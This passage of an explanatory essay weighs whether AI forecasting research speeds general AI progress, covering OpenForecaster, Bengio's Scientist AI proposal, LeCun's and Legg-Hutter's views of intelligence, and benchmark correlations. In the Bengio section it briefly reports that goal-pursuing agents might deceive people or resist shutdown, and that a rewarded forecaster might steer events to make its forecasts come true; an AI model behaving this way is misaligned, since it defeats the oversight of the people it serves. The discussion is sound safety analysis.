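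His reasons were close to Finnveden's. He recalled advisers to the US president who had fitted a cubic curve to COVID-19 cases and concluded that the disease was about to go away. Access to a cheap, competent forecaster might have prevented that mistake. Such a forecaster might also alert people to risks they hadn't considered, such as China stealing the parameters of an OpenAI model.

The bot itself probably caused very little spillover. It used the base model unchanged, as Hendrycks and others had proposed in 2022, and Hendrycks said it contained no new methods. Companies could hardly have learned anything from it about building more capable AI, but they might have learned that forecasting was worth pursuing.

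How companies used that idea would matter more than the bot itself. A company could add a forecasting tool to a chatbot without changing the underlying model, or it could train its next model to forecast, which has more potential for spillover. Phan and colleagues mentioned that training could make their bot far more accurate. In the interview, Hendrycks speculated, without recommending it, that developers might train future models to predict the next day instead of the next token (a word or part of a word). A team that still held the March view would have had good reason to say which kind of integration it wanted.

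### Spillover as the goal

Some researchers would welcome the general AI progress that the center warned about. Chandak, Goel and colleagues built OpenForecaster, a small model trained on about 52,000 questions generated from the news. In the conclusion of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, they write that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for new information efficiently and update its picture of the world correctly. They call these long-standing challenges on the way to general intelligence, and suggest that training forecasters on a larger scale may bring "emergent improvements" in these abilities.

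Training on forecasting may also improve a model more than further practice on exams. An earlier abstract of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* contrasts exam-style problems, which contain all the information needed to solve them, with real decisions, which people mostly make with incomplete information. Forecasting questions also leave out information, but a computer can still check the answers. Training on them might therefore teach a model to handle missing information, which mathematics problems rarely require.

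The team's forum post, *OpenForecaster*, recommends forecasting as a testbed for research on decision-making, search agents, world models and models that keep learning after their initial training, all central topics in general AI research. The post also explains why the team avoided prediction markets as its main source of questions. Sports made up 81% of the questions in Prophet Arena, for example, and a model trained on those would probably learn about sports rather than forecasting in general. The researchers treated the narrowness that the center had asked for as a defect to fix.

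They also released the model, data and code, so any developer can repeat the training on a larger model. So far the evidence falls well short of supporting the hope, because mainly the gains in calibration carried over to other tests in their experiments.

Benchmark builders have similar ambitions. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a live benchmark for AI agents that predict events, was designed to drive the development of agents that match professional analysts in complex reasoning and prediction. If such a benchmark works as intended, it speeds up progress on agents in general.

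People who expect faster AI progress to do more good than harm would welcome forecasting research that advances general AI. Better general reasoning would help in medicine, science and business, and forecasting would be one more way to get it. They have no reason to keep a forecasting method narrow unless that improves its forecasts.

### Prediction without agency

Bengio shares the center's fear of advanced AI but draws a different conclusion about prediction. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that the main danger comes from agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. An agent might deceive people or resist being switched off because that helps it reach its goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit,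 LawZero, to develop the idea.

A Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The system would not simply pick the best theory. It would weight each theory by how probable the data make it:

P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose someone asks how likely a new chemical is to poison a river. One theory has a probability of 75% and implies a 2% chance of harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 25% and implies a 40% chance. Weighting each estimate by its theory's probability gives 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 11.5%. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 2%, less than a fifth of the combined risk.

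Ordinary outcome-based training could undermine this design. A model's forecasts can affect what happens if many people read them, so a model rewarded for being right might learn to make its forecasts come true. Bengio and his colleagues want to isolate the training objective from the real world so that influencing events doesn't increase the model's reward.

The main objection is that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could query the predictor for which of a hundred actions is most likely to make a company richer, carry out that action, observe the result and repeat. The whole system would pursue a goal even though the predictor has none, and it would do so better as the predictor improved. Companies would have strong commercial reasons to build such a system, and existing scaffolds have language models plan and act in much this way.

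As a partial answer, Bengio and his colleagues propose also using the predictor as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit. With a limit of 5%, it would stop the agent from releasing the chemical in the example. This protects people only if the agent's operator uses the guardrail. Someone with a copy of the predictor could leave the guardrail out, so the proposal also depends on who gets access to the system.

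A predictor may also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Finnveden suggests that an AI trained to predict the stock market might develop many powerful methods and hypotheses while its developers saw only prices. A Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by making its theories explicit, but researchers would still have to make sure that its predictions actually came from those theories.

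Bengio is asking for a system that can explain almost any data, rather than the narrow forecaster the center is asking for. Such a system would be highly capable by Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition, and it would probably do very well on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests would show a large spillover but not whether the system had goals.

### Facts and values

Finnveden and the Center for AI Safety both broadly want society to understand advanced AI in time to handle it safely. They disagree mostly about two factual questions, which evidence could help resolve: how much forecasting research adds to what companies would achieve anyway, and how much important decisions would improve with better forecasts.

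The OpenForecaster team and the center both think that work on forecasting might make AI more capable in general. They disagree mostly about whether faster progress is welcome, so an experiment confirming the effect would encourage the team but alarm the center.

Bengio and the center agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They disagree about whether developers can build a system that predicts the world very well while preventing both the system and its users from turning that skill into action.

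## Does the link between prediction and intelligence cover forecasting?

The cautious argument begins with LeCun's slogan that "prediction is the essence of intelligence". Serious theory supports the slogan, but only if "prediction" means predicting almost everything a system encounters, including the next word in a sentence and the results of its own actions. Forecasting elections and wars is a small part of that, so getting better at it needn't make a system more intelligent overall.

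### What LeCun meant by prediction

Zou and colleagues quoted the slogan without giving a source. LeCun (2017) put it almost the same way in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides for a talk: "The essence of intelligence is the ability to predict."

The talk was largely about common sense, and one of its examples was the sentence "Mike picked up his bag and left the room". LeCun (2016) used nearly the same sentence in an earlier Paris lecture, *L'apprentissage Profond*, and listed what a listener infers from it: the man stood up, walked to the door and opened it, he and his bag are no longer in the room, and he probably didn't dematerialise. Hardly any of this is in the sentence, but people fill it in because they know how the world works.

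LeCun counts any filling-in of missing information as prediction. This includes inferring the future from the past, inferring past events from the present, completing the part of a scene that falls on the eye's blind spot, and guessing missing words. Developers teach a machine to do this by hiding part of its input and training it to predict that part from the rest. Language models learn mainly in this way, by predicting the next token of a text. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says the hope is that a system trained to predict will come to understand the underlying structure of its material. For example, a system that predicts video well should learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently.

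LeCun also had a quantitative reason to favour this kind of learning. In the 2017 slides, he estimated that a machine gets a few bits of information per trial from reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits from labelled examples, and millions from predicting video frames, though he called those millions "unreliable". He compared the three to the cherry, the icing and the sponge of a cake. His slogan is about the sponge, but training a forecaster on outcomes is a form of reinforcement learning, which he compared to the cherry.

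### Prediction and compression

Information theory gives a precise reason to think that predicting everything would take intelligence. Predicting data well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task.

Suppose someone wants to record the winners of many elections in as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible. Four parties stand each time, and their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They can write 0 for the favourite, 10 for the next party, and 110 and 111 for the other two. This takes 1.75 bits per election on average, compared with 2 bits for a code that treats all parties alike. In general, the best code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome with probability *p*, so more likely outcomes get shorter codes.

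Better forecasts therefore save space. If the recorder can predict the winning party seven times in eight, the average falls to about 0.74 bits, provided that she encodes many results together. Conversely, a code that uses *L* bits for an outcome implicitly gives it a probability of 2^−*L*, so anyone with a good compression method also has a good prediction method.

Metaculus uses the same logarithm to compare bots with Pros. The bot team's average score in the second quarter of 2025 was −20, which means that encoding the outcomes using its forecasts would have taken about 0.29 more bits per question than using the Pros' forecasts.

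Next-token training reduces the number of bits a model needs to encode its training text. The model has to multiply to save bits on the number after "17 × 23 =", and it has to follow the argument to save bits on the next line of a proof. Compressing a vast and varied collection of text therefore rewards almost every kind of knowledge and reasoning, whereas compressing a list of election winners rewards only what helps predict elections.

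Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s and 1970s, describes an ideal predictor for any data. The predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and takes a weighted average of their predictions about what comes next. A program's weight halves with every extra bit of its length. This resembles Bengio's plan to weight theories by their probability, with simpler theories starting out as more probable.

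*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates why simplicity matters with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next. If the program for this formula were 30 bits longer than the program for "add 2 each time", Solomonoff's method would give it about a billionth of the weight. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but it shows that a single rule could in principle predict anything with a pattern that a program can express.

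### Intelligence as success across environments

Legg and Hutter don't define intelligence as prediction, however. In their definition, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−*K*(μ) × *V*(π, μ)

where π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Simple environments count most, for the same reason that short programs get more votes in Solomonoff's theory. As Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain, the measure grew out of that theory.

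The best possible agent by this measure predicts using Solomonoff's method, works through all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The ideal agent therefore needs to choose actions as well as predict.

One narrow skill also adds little to a system's score on this measure. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly and could do nothing else. They rate it below a crude learning program that learns basic patterns across environments, because Deep Blue earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment but does poorly in simpler ones. A system that could only answer forecasting tournament questions would score badly for the same reason.

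Not everyone accepts the theory. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the preference for simple explanations that determines the weights. Some researchers also define intelligence as prediction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which considers that definition among others, describes one way to reconcile it with goals, which is to treat each prediction error as a negative reward. Predicting well then becomes a goal, but it is only one of many, and Legg and Hutter's measure covers them all.

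### World models in general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that any agent, even an imperfect one, that can achieve a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. "World model" is a loose term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and people also use it for video generators and simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean estimates of how likely each next state of the environment is, given the current state and the agent's action.

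Their proof works by inferring the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose a robot's grip works 70% of the time. Before the robot makes 100 attempts, an experimenter has it choose between two goals, succeeding more than *k* times or at most *k* times. A competent robot will choose the first goal if *k* is 50 and the second if *k* is 90. Its choice switches when *k* is around 70, which reveals the 70% success rate even if nobody designed the robot to estimate it.

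The estimate is accurate to within

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *P* is the true probability, *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with a 10% shortfall, goals of 51 steps pin the probability down to within about 10 percentage points. Goals of 501 steps pin it down to within about 3. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate world model.

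The proof assumes that the agent observes its whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a small simulated environment with 20 states. They recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

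The theorem allows large gaps in an agent's knowledge. An agent that only pursues immediate results needs no world model. Agents can also be ignorant of rare events, which include most wars. If an event has a 0.1% chance, the 51-step agent's estimate can be off by almost 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven times the true figure.

### From world models to elections

The theorem supports inferring predictive ability from general ability, because an agent that can reliably achieve many long-term goals in an environment must be able to predict that environment. A delivery robot has to predict doors and traffic but not elections. An agent running a country's foreign policy for ten years would probably need to predict elections and wars quite well.

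The cautious argument needs the reverse inference, from better forecasting to greater general ability, and the theorem doesn't support it. A system that predicts an environment well may still be unable to achieve anything in it, because it has no way of choosing actions. Even with a good planner, a model of elections would help only with goals that depend on elections. Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment has a fixed set of states, unchanging probabilities and a route from every state to every other. These assumptions fit a machine much better than they fit history, because the world can't return to its state in 1914.

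If anything, the theorem helps explain why companies get good forecasters as a by-product. Agents trained to handle longer tasks in human affairs have to learn how those affairs tend to go. In that case, progress in general AI causes progress in forecasting, the opposite of the spillover that worries safety researchers.

A weaker version of the premise is still reasonable, because forecasting probably uses a broad world model. Unlike chess, a single game with fixed rules, forecasting questions can be about almost anything. In Autocast, 31% of questions were about politics, 22% about social matters, 21% about science and technology, and 20% about the economy. To do well on all of these, a system needs to know about much of the human world. Whether forecasting practice also improves the system's world model depends partly on how much it can learn from the outcomes.

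### How much outcomes can teach

The largest training set described so far, from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, has 52,183 questions. The answers are usually one to three words long, such as the name of a person or place. An answer carries 10 bits if the model starts with 1,024 equally likely candidates. This is a generous estimate, because the question and its accompanying news articles usually leave fewer candidates. At 10 bits each, the answers carry about 520,000 bits in total, as much as a text file of about 11,000 words. Rewards can't add to this total, because they only measure how well an attempt matches the answer.

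Developers pretrain modern models on trillions of tokens. Even at one bit per token, one trillion tokens would supply nearly two million times as much information as the forecasting answers. Yes-or-no questions provide still less, at most one bit each on average. If all 1,000 questions in ForecastBench were yes-or-no, they would yield at most 1,000 bits, about the size of two lines of text. So a model can't learn much about the world from outcomes alone. Nearly all its information about politics or economics comes from pretraining and the news it reads before answering.

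Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding also supplies very few bits of information. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, and a program either passes its tests or fails. But this training helped turn language models into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and people now use them for much more than mathematics.

A few bits can have a large effect by selecting among things the model can already do. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million. If a pretrained model sometimes checks its sources, considers the opposite view and starts from how often similar events happen, a modest number of rewards could make it do so nearly every time. These habits might well be useful outside forecasting. Because outcomes carry so few bits, they are unlikely to give a model much new knowledge, but they could still improve its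 reasoning.

Forecasting rewards are much noisier than mathematical ones, however, because a well-judged forecast of 70% looks bad three times in ten. If an event has a true chance of 70%, forecasting 70% instead of 60% improves a model's expected Brier score by only 0.01. On a single question, the score improves by 0.07 if the event happens and worsens by 0.13 if it doesn't. A developer would need about 340 independent questions of this kind to distinguish the improvement from luck with reasonable confidence. Chandak, Goel and colleagues mostly avoided yes-or-no questions for a related reason, since bad reasoning still gets about half of them right. Forecasting should therefore teach a model less per question than mathematics does, even if the lessons are broad.

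### Prediction and planning

LeCun's slides contain a second formula, "Reasoning = Prediction + Planning". His ideal agent proposes actions, simulates the result of each, and takes the one whose predicted result it rates best. The simulation is prediction, while proposing and comparing the actions is planning, and an agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom receives a small reward every turn. If it climbs, it receives nothing that turn, but on the next turn it slides down and receives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only its next reward will nearly always stay at the bottom. Another agent could keep the same records of past rewards but choose by the sum of its next two rewards. It would climb, and it would do better because it looks further ahead.

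Some people doubt that prediction and action are so separate. LeCun told The Register in an earlier interview that intelligence is "all about prediction". Discussing this claim on LessWrong under *AI researcher Yann LeCun on AI function*, one reader argued that a system able to predict everything an intelligent agent does must be just as intelligent as that agent. Language models give this argument some force, because they learned to write by predicting what people write. But the argument applies to predicting an expert's choices in detail, and forecasting whether a ceasefire will hold until June doesn't require working out what a skilled negotiator should say next.

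A planner may not be able to decide what to do from a forecast alone, even a correct one. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 30% chance of a strike at a company that has a one-in-three chance of raising wages. The risk might be 10% with a raise and 40% without one, or 30% either way. The forecast is equally good in both cases, but a raise would make a strike less likely only in the first. The world models in Richens and colleagues' theorem contain this kind of information because they give separate probabilities for each action.

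Forecasts still help a planner with events it can't influence. A company deciding how much fuel to buy benefits from a good forecast of the oil price, since its purchase will hardly move the market. An AI agent running the company would benefit too. The gain would be largest in areas such as finance and logistics, where outside events matter a lot.

### Irreducible uncertainty

Some events may be impossible to forecast much better than people already do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Alexander quotes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, argue that the world contains a lot of "irreducible error", which no forecaster can avoid because the events themselves are partly random. They think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in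 teams with simple software.

The limit is the average Brier score a forecaster gets by stating the true chance, such as 0.21 for events with a 70% chance. The true chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who reads the papers might rightly give a candidate a 70% chance of winning, while someone with better polls might rightly give 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore about how much useful information remains for AI to find or to interpret better. Chandak, Goel and colleagues agree that the predictability of social systems has a limit but write that nobody yet knows where it is.

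Alexander disagrees with much else that Narayanan and Kapoor have written, but he admits he hasn't found a decisive refutation of this claim. He proposes watching whether AI forecasters stop improving once they match the best people. By his test, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right if the bots stop there, and are wrong if the bots keep improving. Writing in mid-2026, he expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. Bot teams have since roughly matched the Pros on Metaculus, but that fits both views, because improving bots would reach the human level whether or not they were about to stop improving.

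In his later *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun argues that intelligence depends on dropping details nobody can predict. Physicists, for example, predict the pressure of a gas by ignoring the paths of its molecules. Forecasters in a tournament have less freedom to choose what to predict, because someone else writes the questions. If a question depends on something close to chance, such as a few thousand votes in one state, practising on it teaches them very little.

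A low ceiling would limit how much skill a model could gain from training on outcomes, and so how much could spread to other tasks, because further rewards would mostly reflect luck once the model neared the ceiling. It would also limit the benefits, since AI could give governments faster and cheaper forecasts than good human teams can, but not much better ones. It would do little to limit spillover through search tools and benchmarks, which AI companies can use no matter how unpredictable elections are.

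## Does forecasting skill track general capability?

Forecasting skill tracks general capability closely among AI models, with a correlation of 0.86 in a November 2026 comparison of 24 models. The two are also correlated among people, but much more weakly. The AI results support the second premise of the cautious argument, that AI systems forecast well largely because they are capable in general. They don't show that better forecasting makes a model more capable.

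A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. Squaring an ordinary correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of it. Most of the figures for AI models below are rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two tests put the models.

### Intelligence and forecasting in people

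In 2022 the Autocast team argued that forecasting world events is a specific skill, because people can partly learn it and IQ hardly predicts it at the extremes. The team accepted that IQ predicts it to some extent, citing a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of a large forecasting tournament, the Good Judgment Project.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, summarise Mellers's finding that quantitative reasoning, reflective thinking, open-mindedness and knowledge of the subject were good predictors of accuracy. They then tested similar measures in a new tournament, which a research agency of the US intelligence services ran in 2018. Volunteers first took about 50 minutes of tests, including number sequences, pattern puzzles and word problems with a tempting wrong answer. The analysis covered 326 people who each made at least five forecasts,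 on questions such as who would win Mexico's presidential election.

People with higher intelligence scores made better forecasts. But intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence, age, gender and education together explained only 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between forecasters, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.37.

Luck makes simple correlations between a test and a season's forecasts look even weaker. Himmelstein and colleagues split their 188 questions into an earlier and a later half, and forecasters' accuracy on one half correlated at only 0.36 to 0.40 with their accuracy on the other. With that much luck, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate at only about 0.6 with accuracy on one half.

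A longer list of mental tasks predicts forecasting accuracy better. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a Forecasting Research Institute team led by Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. The test includes real forecasting questions, so that figure partly comes from measuring forecasting skill directly. The newsletter Telling the Future, in a post also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that in an earlier version the mental tasks alone explained around 40% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.63.

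Some of those tasks come close to forecasting. In one, people revise a probability given new information, and another tests whether they think 9 in 100 is more than 1 in 10. The team found that sensitivity to base rates (how often things of a given kind happen) and skill at revising probabilities predicted accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of intelligence. So good forecasters have skills that IQ tests don't measure. But these skills aren't narrow in the way the Autocast team hoped, because a model that got better at revising its beliefs would probably also get better at diagnosing diseases and interpreting experiments.

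### The claim about extremes

The Autocast team's claim about the extremes is partly right. Telling the Future notes that the earlier version of the test identified the worst forecasters better than the best. In the later version, two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, compared with the quarter expected by chance, but the other third did not.

One explanation is that the best forecasters have some special ability that the tests don't measure. Another is restriction of range, which weakens a correlation in any group whose members are all alike. If two traits correlate at *r* in the whole population, and the spread of one of them within a selected group is only *u* times as wide, the correlation in that group is roughly

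*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose intelligence and forecasting skill correlate at 0.50 in the population. The most intelligent tenth of people differ from one another in intelligence only about 41% as much as people in general do, so the correlation among them falls to about 0.23, even though an extra IQ point still predicts the same gain in forecasting skill. Selecting people for forecasting skill, as researchers do with superforecasters, also lowers the correlation. It may be lower across whole tournaments too, since people who volunteer to forecast world events for months are probably not typical.

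A weak correlation among the best forecasters is therefore poor evidence that forecasting is a separate skill. The Autocast paper's risk sheet leaves unchecked the box for skills that general cognitive ability strongly predicts. That was defensible for people, given correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between cognitive ability and forecasting skill. But AI models differ from one another far more than tournament volunteers do, so the human results are a poor guide to them.

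### ForecastBench in 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the link in AI models when it launched its benchmark, *ForecastBench*. The benchmark draws on four prediction markets and forecasting sites and on five databases, such as Wikipedia and a record of armed conflicts. Software uses templates to turn the databases into questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Models must forecast the answer to each of these database questions for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. Half of the 1,000 questions in the first set paired two events, and models had to give the probability of each combination of outcomes.

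The first round tested 17 general models with no extra training in forecasting. On the 200 questions that people also answered, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, and the median forecast of 500 members of the public scored 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when the researchers showed it the crowd's forecasts on market questions and 0.136 when they didn't. Giving models recent news did not improve their scores.

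The models' Brier scores correlated at −0.68 (p = 0.003) with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The correlation is negative because lower Brier scores are better. Brier scores also correlated at −0.67 with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.046). Each measure alone accounted for a little under half of the variation in Brier scores.

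These results are now dated. The researchers projected that models would match superforecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute, but the top of their confidence interval was almost 900 times the bottom. General models have since kept improving. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that GPT-4.5, a general model from OpenAI, had the best score of any AI model, 0.101, on an updated version of the benchmark.

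### How to tell whether a benchmark measures capability

Ren and colleagues developed a general test for this because they worried about "safetywashing", which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks make that easy.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This sum, which they called the capabilities score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

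For comparison, they report that the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and 82.2% for a test of moral knowledge. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) had correlations between −28% and −43%, so more capable models were, if anything, easier to trick. Ren and colleagues point out that people had made equally plausible arguments for benchmarks with high and low correlations, and conclude that researchers need to measure the correlation because they can't reliably guess it.

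By these standards, ForecastBench in 2024 looked like an ordinary capability benchmark. Its correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena almost exactly equals the average correlation between two such benchmarks. The comparison is rough because Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of capability, and had only a 62.1% correlation with the capabilities score in Ren and colleagues' data.

### ForecastBench-Sim

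Real events happen only once, so nobody can check whether 3% was the right forecast for a particular plane crash. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions about simulated worlds.

The researchers run a simulation up to a certain moment and save it. A written report describes the world at that moment and its history, and the models forecast from the report alone. The researchers then restart the simulation from the saved moment 1,000 times, changing only the random numbers. If a plane crashes in 30 of the 1,000 replays, the true chance of a crash was about 3%.

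They can then score a forecast against the true chance instead of a single outcome. For ordinary yes-or-no questions, they square the difference between the two, which leaves only the part of the Brier score that a perfect forecaster would have avoided. For rare events, with a true chance of 5% or less, they count the extra bits needed to encode the outcomes using the model's forecasts instead of the true chances. For numerical questions, models give a range of values, and the score penalises ranges that are too wide or miss the answer.

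The three simulators are quite different. Micropolis is an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. Fifteen of its cities ran for decades of game time with no mayor. In FreeCiv, a strategy game, five computer-controlled civilisations compete by expanding, fighting wars and building wonders. Starsim simulates an epidemic among 5,000 people, and models forecast how many will catch the disease with and without a vaccination campaign.

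Lee and colleagues tested 24 general models, from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable. They compared the results with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability that Epoch AI estimates from many public benchmarks. Positive correlations in the table mean that more capable models forecast better:

| Simulator | Task | Correlation with ECI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
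| Micropolis | Numerical questions | 0.82 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Micropolis | Ordinary yes-or-no questions | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Micropolis | Rare events | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| Starsim | Infections without vaccination | 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Starsim | Infections with vaccination | 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| FreeCiv | Numerical questions | 0.59 | 0.22 to 0.82 |
| FreeCiv | Questions after one fact about the future is revealed | 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.65 |
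| FreeCiv | Rare events | 0.34 | −0.09 to 0.67 |
| FreeCiv | Ordinary yes-or-no questions | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |

A combined score across all nine tasks correlates with the ECI at 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.93. This is higher than any figure in the table, partly because combining tasks cancels some of the noise. Leaving out any one task hardly changes the correlation, which is slightly higher than the one between the two college entrance exams.

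Ren and colleagues would take such a high correlation as a warning that the benchmark mostly measures capability. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring, because they think a benchmark of real skill should agree with broad measures of capability. Both readings are fair, since it would be strange for a forecasting benchmark to have nothing to do with reasoning or knowledge. But for anyone worried about spillover, it matters that the benchmark's builders were hoping for a high correlation.

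The result has two limits. The models worked without search tools or other scaffolding, and mostly at their lowest reasoning setting, so the result applies to base models and is only weak evidence about complete forecasting systems. The panel also runs from weak models to some of the strongest, and correlations are higher across a wider range of ability. Among the eight models with the highest ECI scores, the published figures give a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the index is clearly better at separating good forecasters from poor ones than at picking the best.

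The epidemic results are relevant to planning because the vaccination task required models to predict the effect of an action. More capable models made better predictions, and all 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. When there was no vaccine, however, only seven of the 24 models beat a forecast from standard textbook equations, which used only the report the models were given.

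### The weak result in the strategy game

Every model did badly in FreeCiv, which probably explains the correlation of only 0.18. The result is therefore weak evidence that some kinds of forecasting don't depend on general capability.

On these 750 questions, none of the 24 models beat always answering 50% or using a simple base rate taken from other games. Always answering 50% would have given an average score of 0.075, and the best model scored 0.103 (lower is better). All 24 models gave probabilities that were too low on average. A model's score depended mostly on the size of this bias, which had almost no relation to the ECI.

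The models' ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones did correlate with the ECI, at 0.72, though every model was poor at it. The correlation falls to 0.47 if the questions are weighted to resemble the full pool they came from. If Lee and colleagues had corrected each model's forecasts with the best straight-line adjustment, the ranking would have depended only on this ability and would have correlated with the ECI at 0.72 instead of 0.18.

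The bias also explains why models that did well on FreeCiv's rare events tended to do badly on its ordinary questions, with a correlation of −0.70 between the two rankings. GPT-5 Nano came second on rare events and 23rd on ordinary questions. Habitually giving low probabilities improves a model's score on rare events, even if the model has no insight into the game, but lowers its score on ordinary questions.

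A low correlation with capability can mislead anyone who wants it in a forecasting benchmark, because asking questions that no model can answer can also produce one. Ren and colleagues similarly warn that a low correlation doesn't show whether a benchmark is good.

### Is there a separate forecasting skill?

Two forecasting benchmarks may agree simply because both reflect general capability. Partial correlation is a way to check. It estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of equal capability. If the two benchmarks correlate with each other at *a*, and with general capability at *b* and *c*, the partial correlation is

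(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

Suppose two benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.80, and each correlates with capability at 0.85. If capability were the only thing they shared, they would correlate at 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which is only slightly below 0.80. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225) = 0.28.

Lee and colleagues made this calculation for three benchmarks of real-world forecasting: ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureEval, which is Metaculus's ranking of models.

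| Benchmark | Models in common | Correlation with ForecastBench-Sim | Correlation with ECI | Partial correlation with ForecastBench-Sim | 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.59 | −0.04 to 0.88 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.47 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | 0.62 | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.49 |

The first two partial correlations are weak evidence of a forecasting skill beyond general capability, but all three intervals include zero. The interval for Prophet Arena, which has only nine models, covers nearly every possible value. The ForecastBench figure is negative because ForecastBench scores correlate with simulated-world scores less than their shared link to capability would predict. On the 17 models in common, the correlation with the ECI is 0.79 for the simulated worlds and 0.62 for ForecastBench,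 so the expected correlation between the two is 0.79 × 0.62 = 0.49, compared with an actual correlation of 0.37.

It isn't clear why ForecastBench differs from the other benchmarks. Six of the eight most capable models have no ForecastBench score, which narrows the range of capability. That can't be the whole reason, because on the 14 models with scores on both FutureEval and ForecastBench, the simulated worlds correlate at 0.85 with FutureEval and 0.46 with ForecastBench. Part of the reason may be that models can copy market prices on half of ForecastBench.

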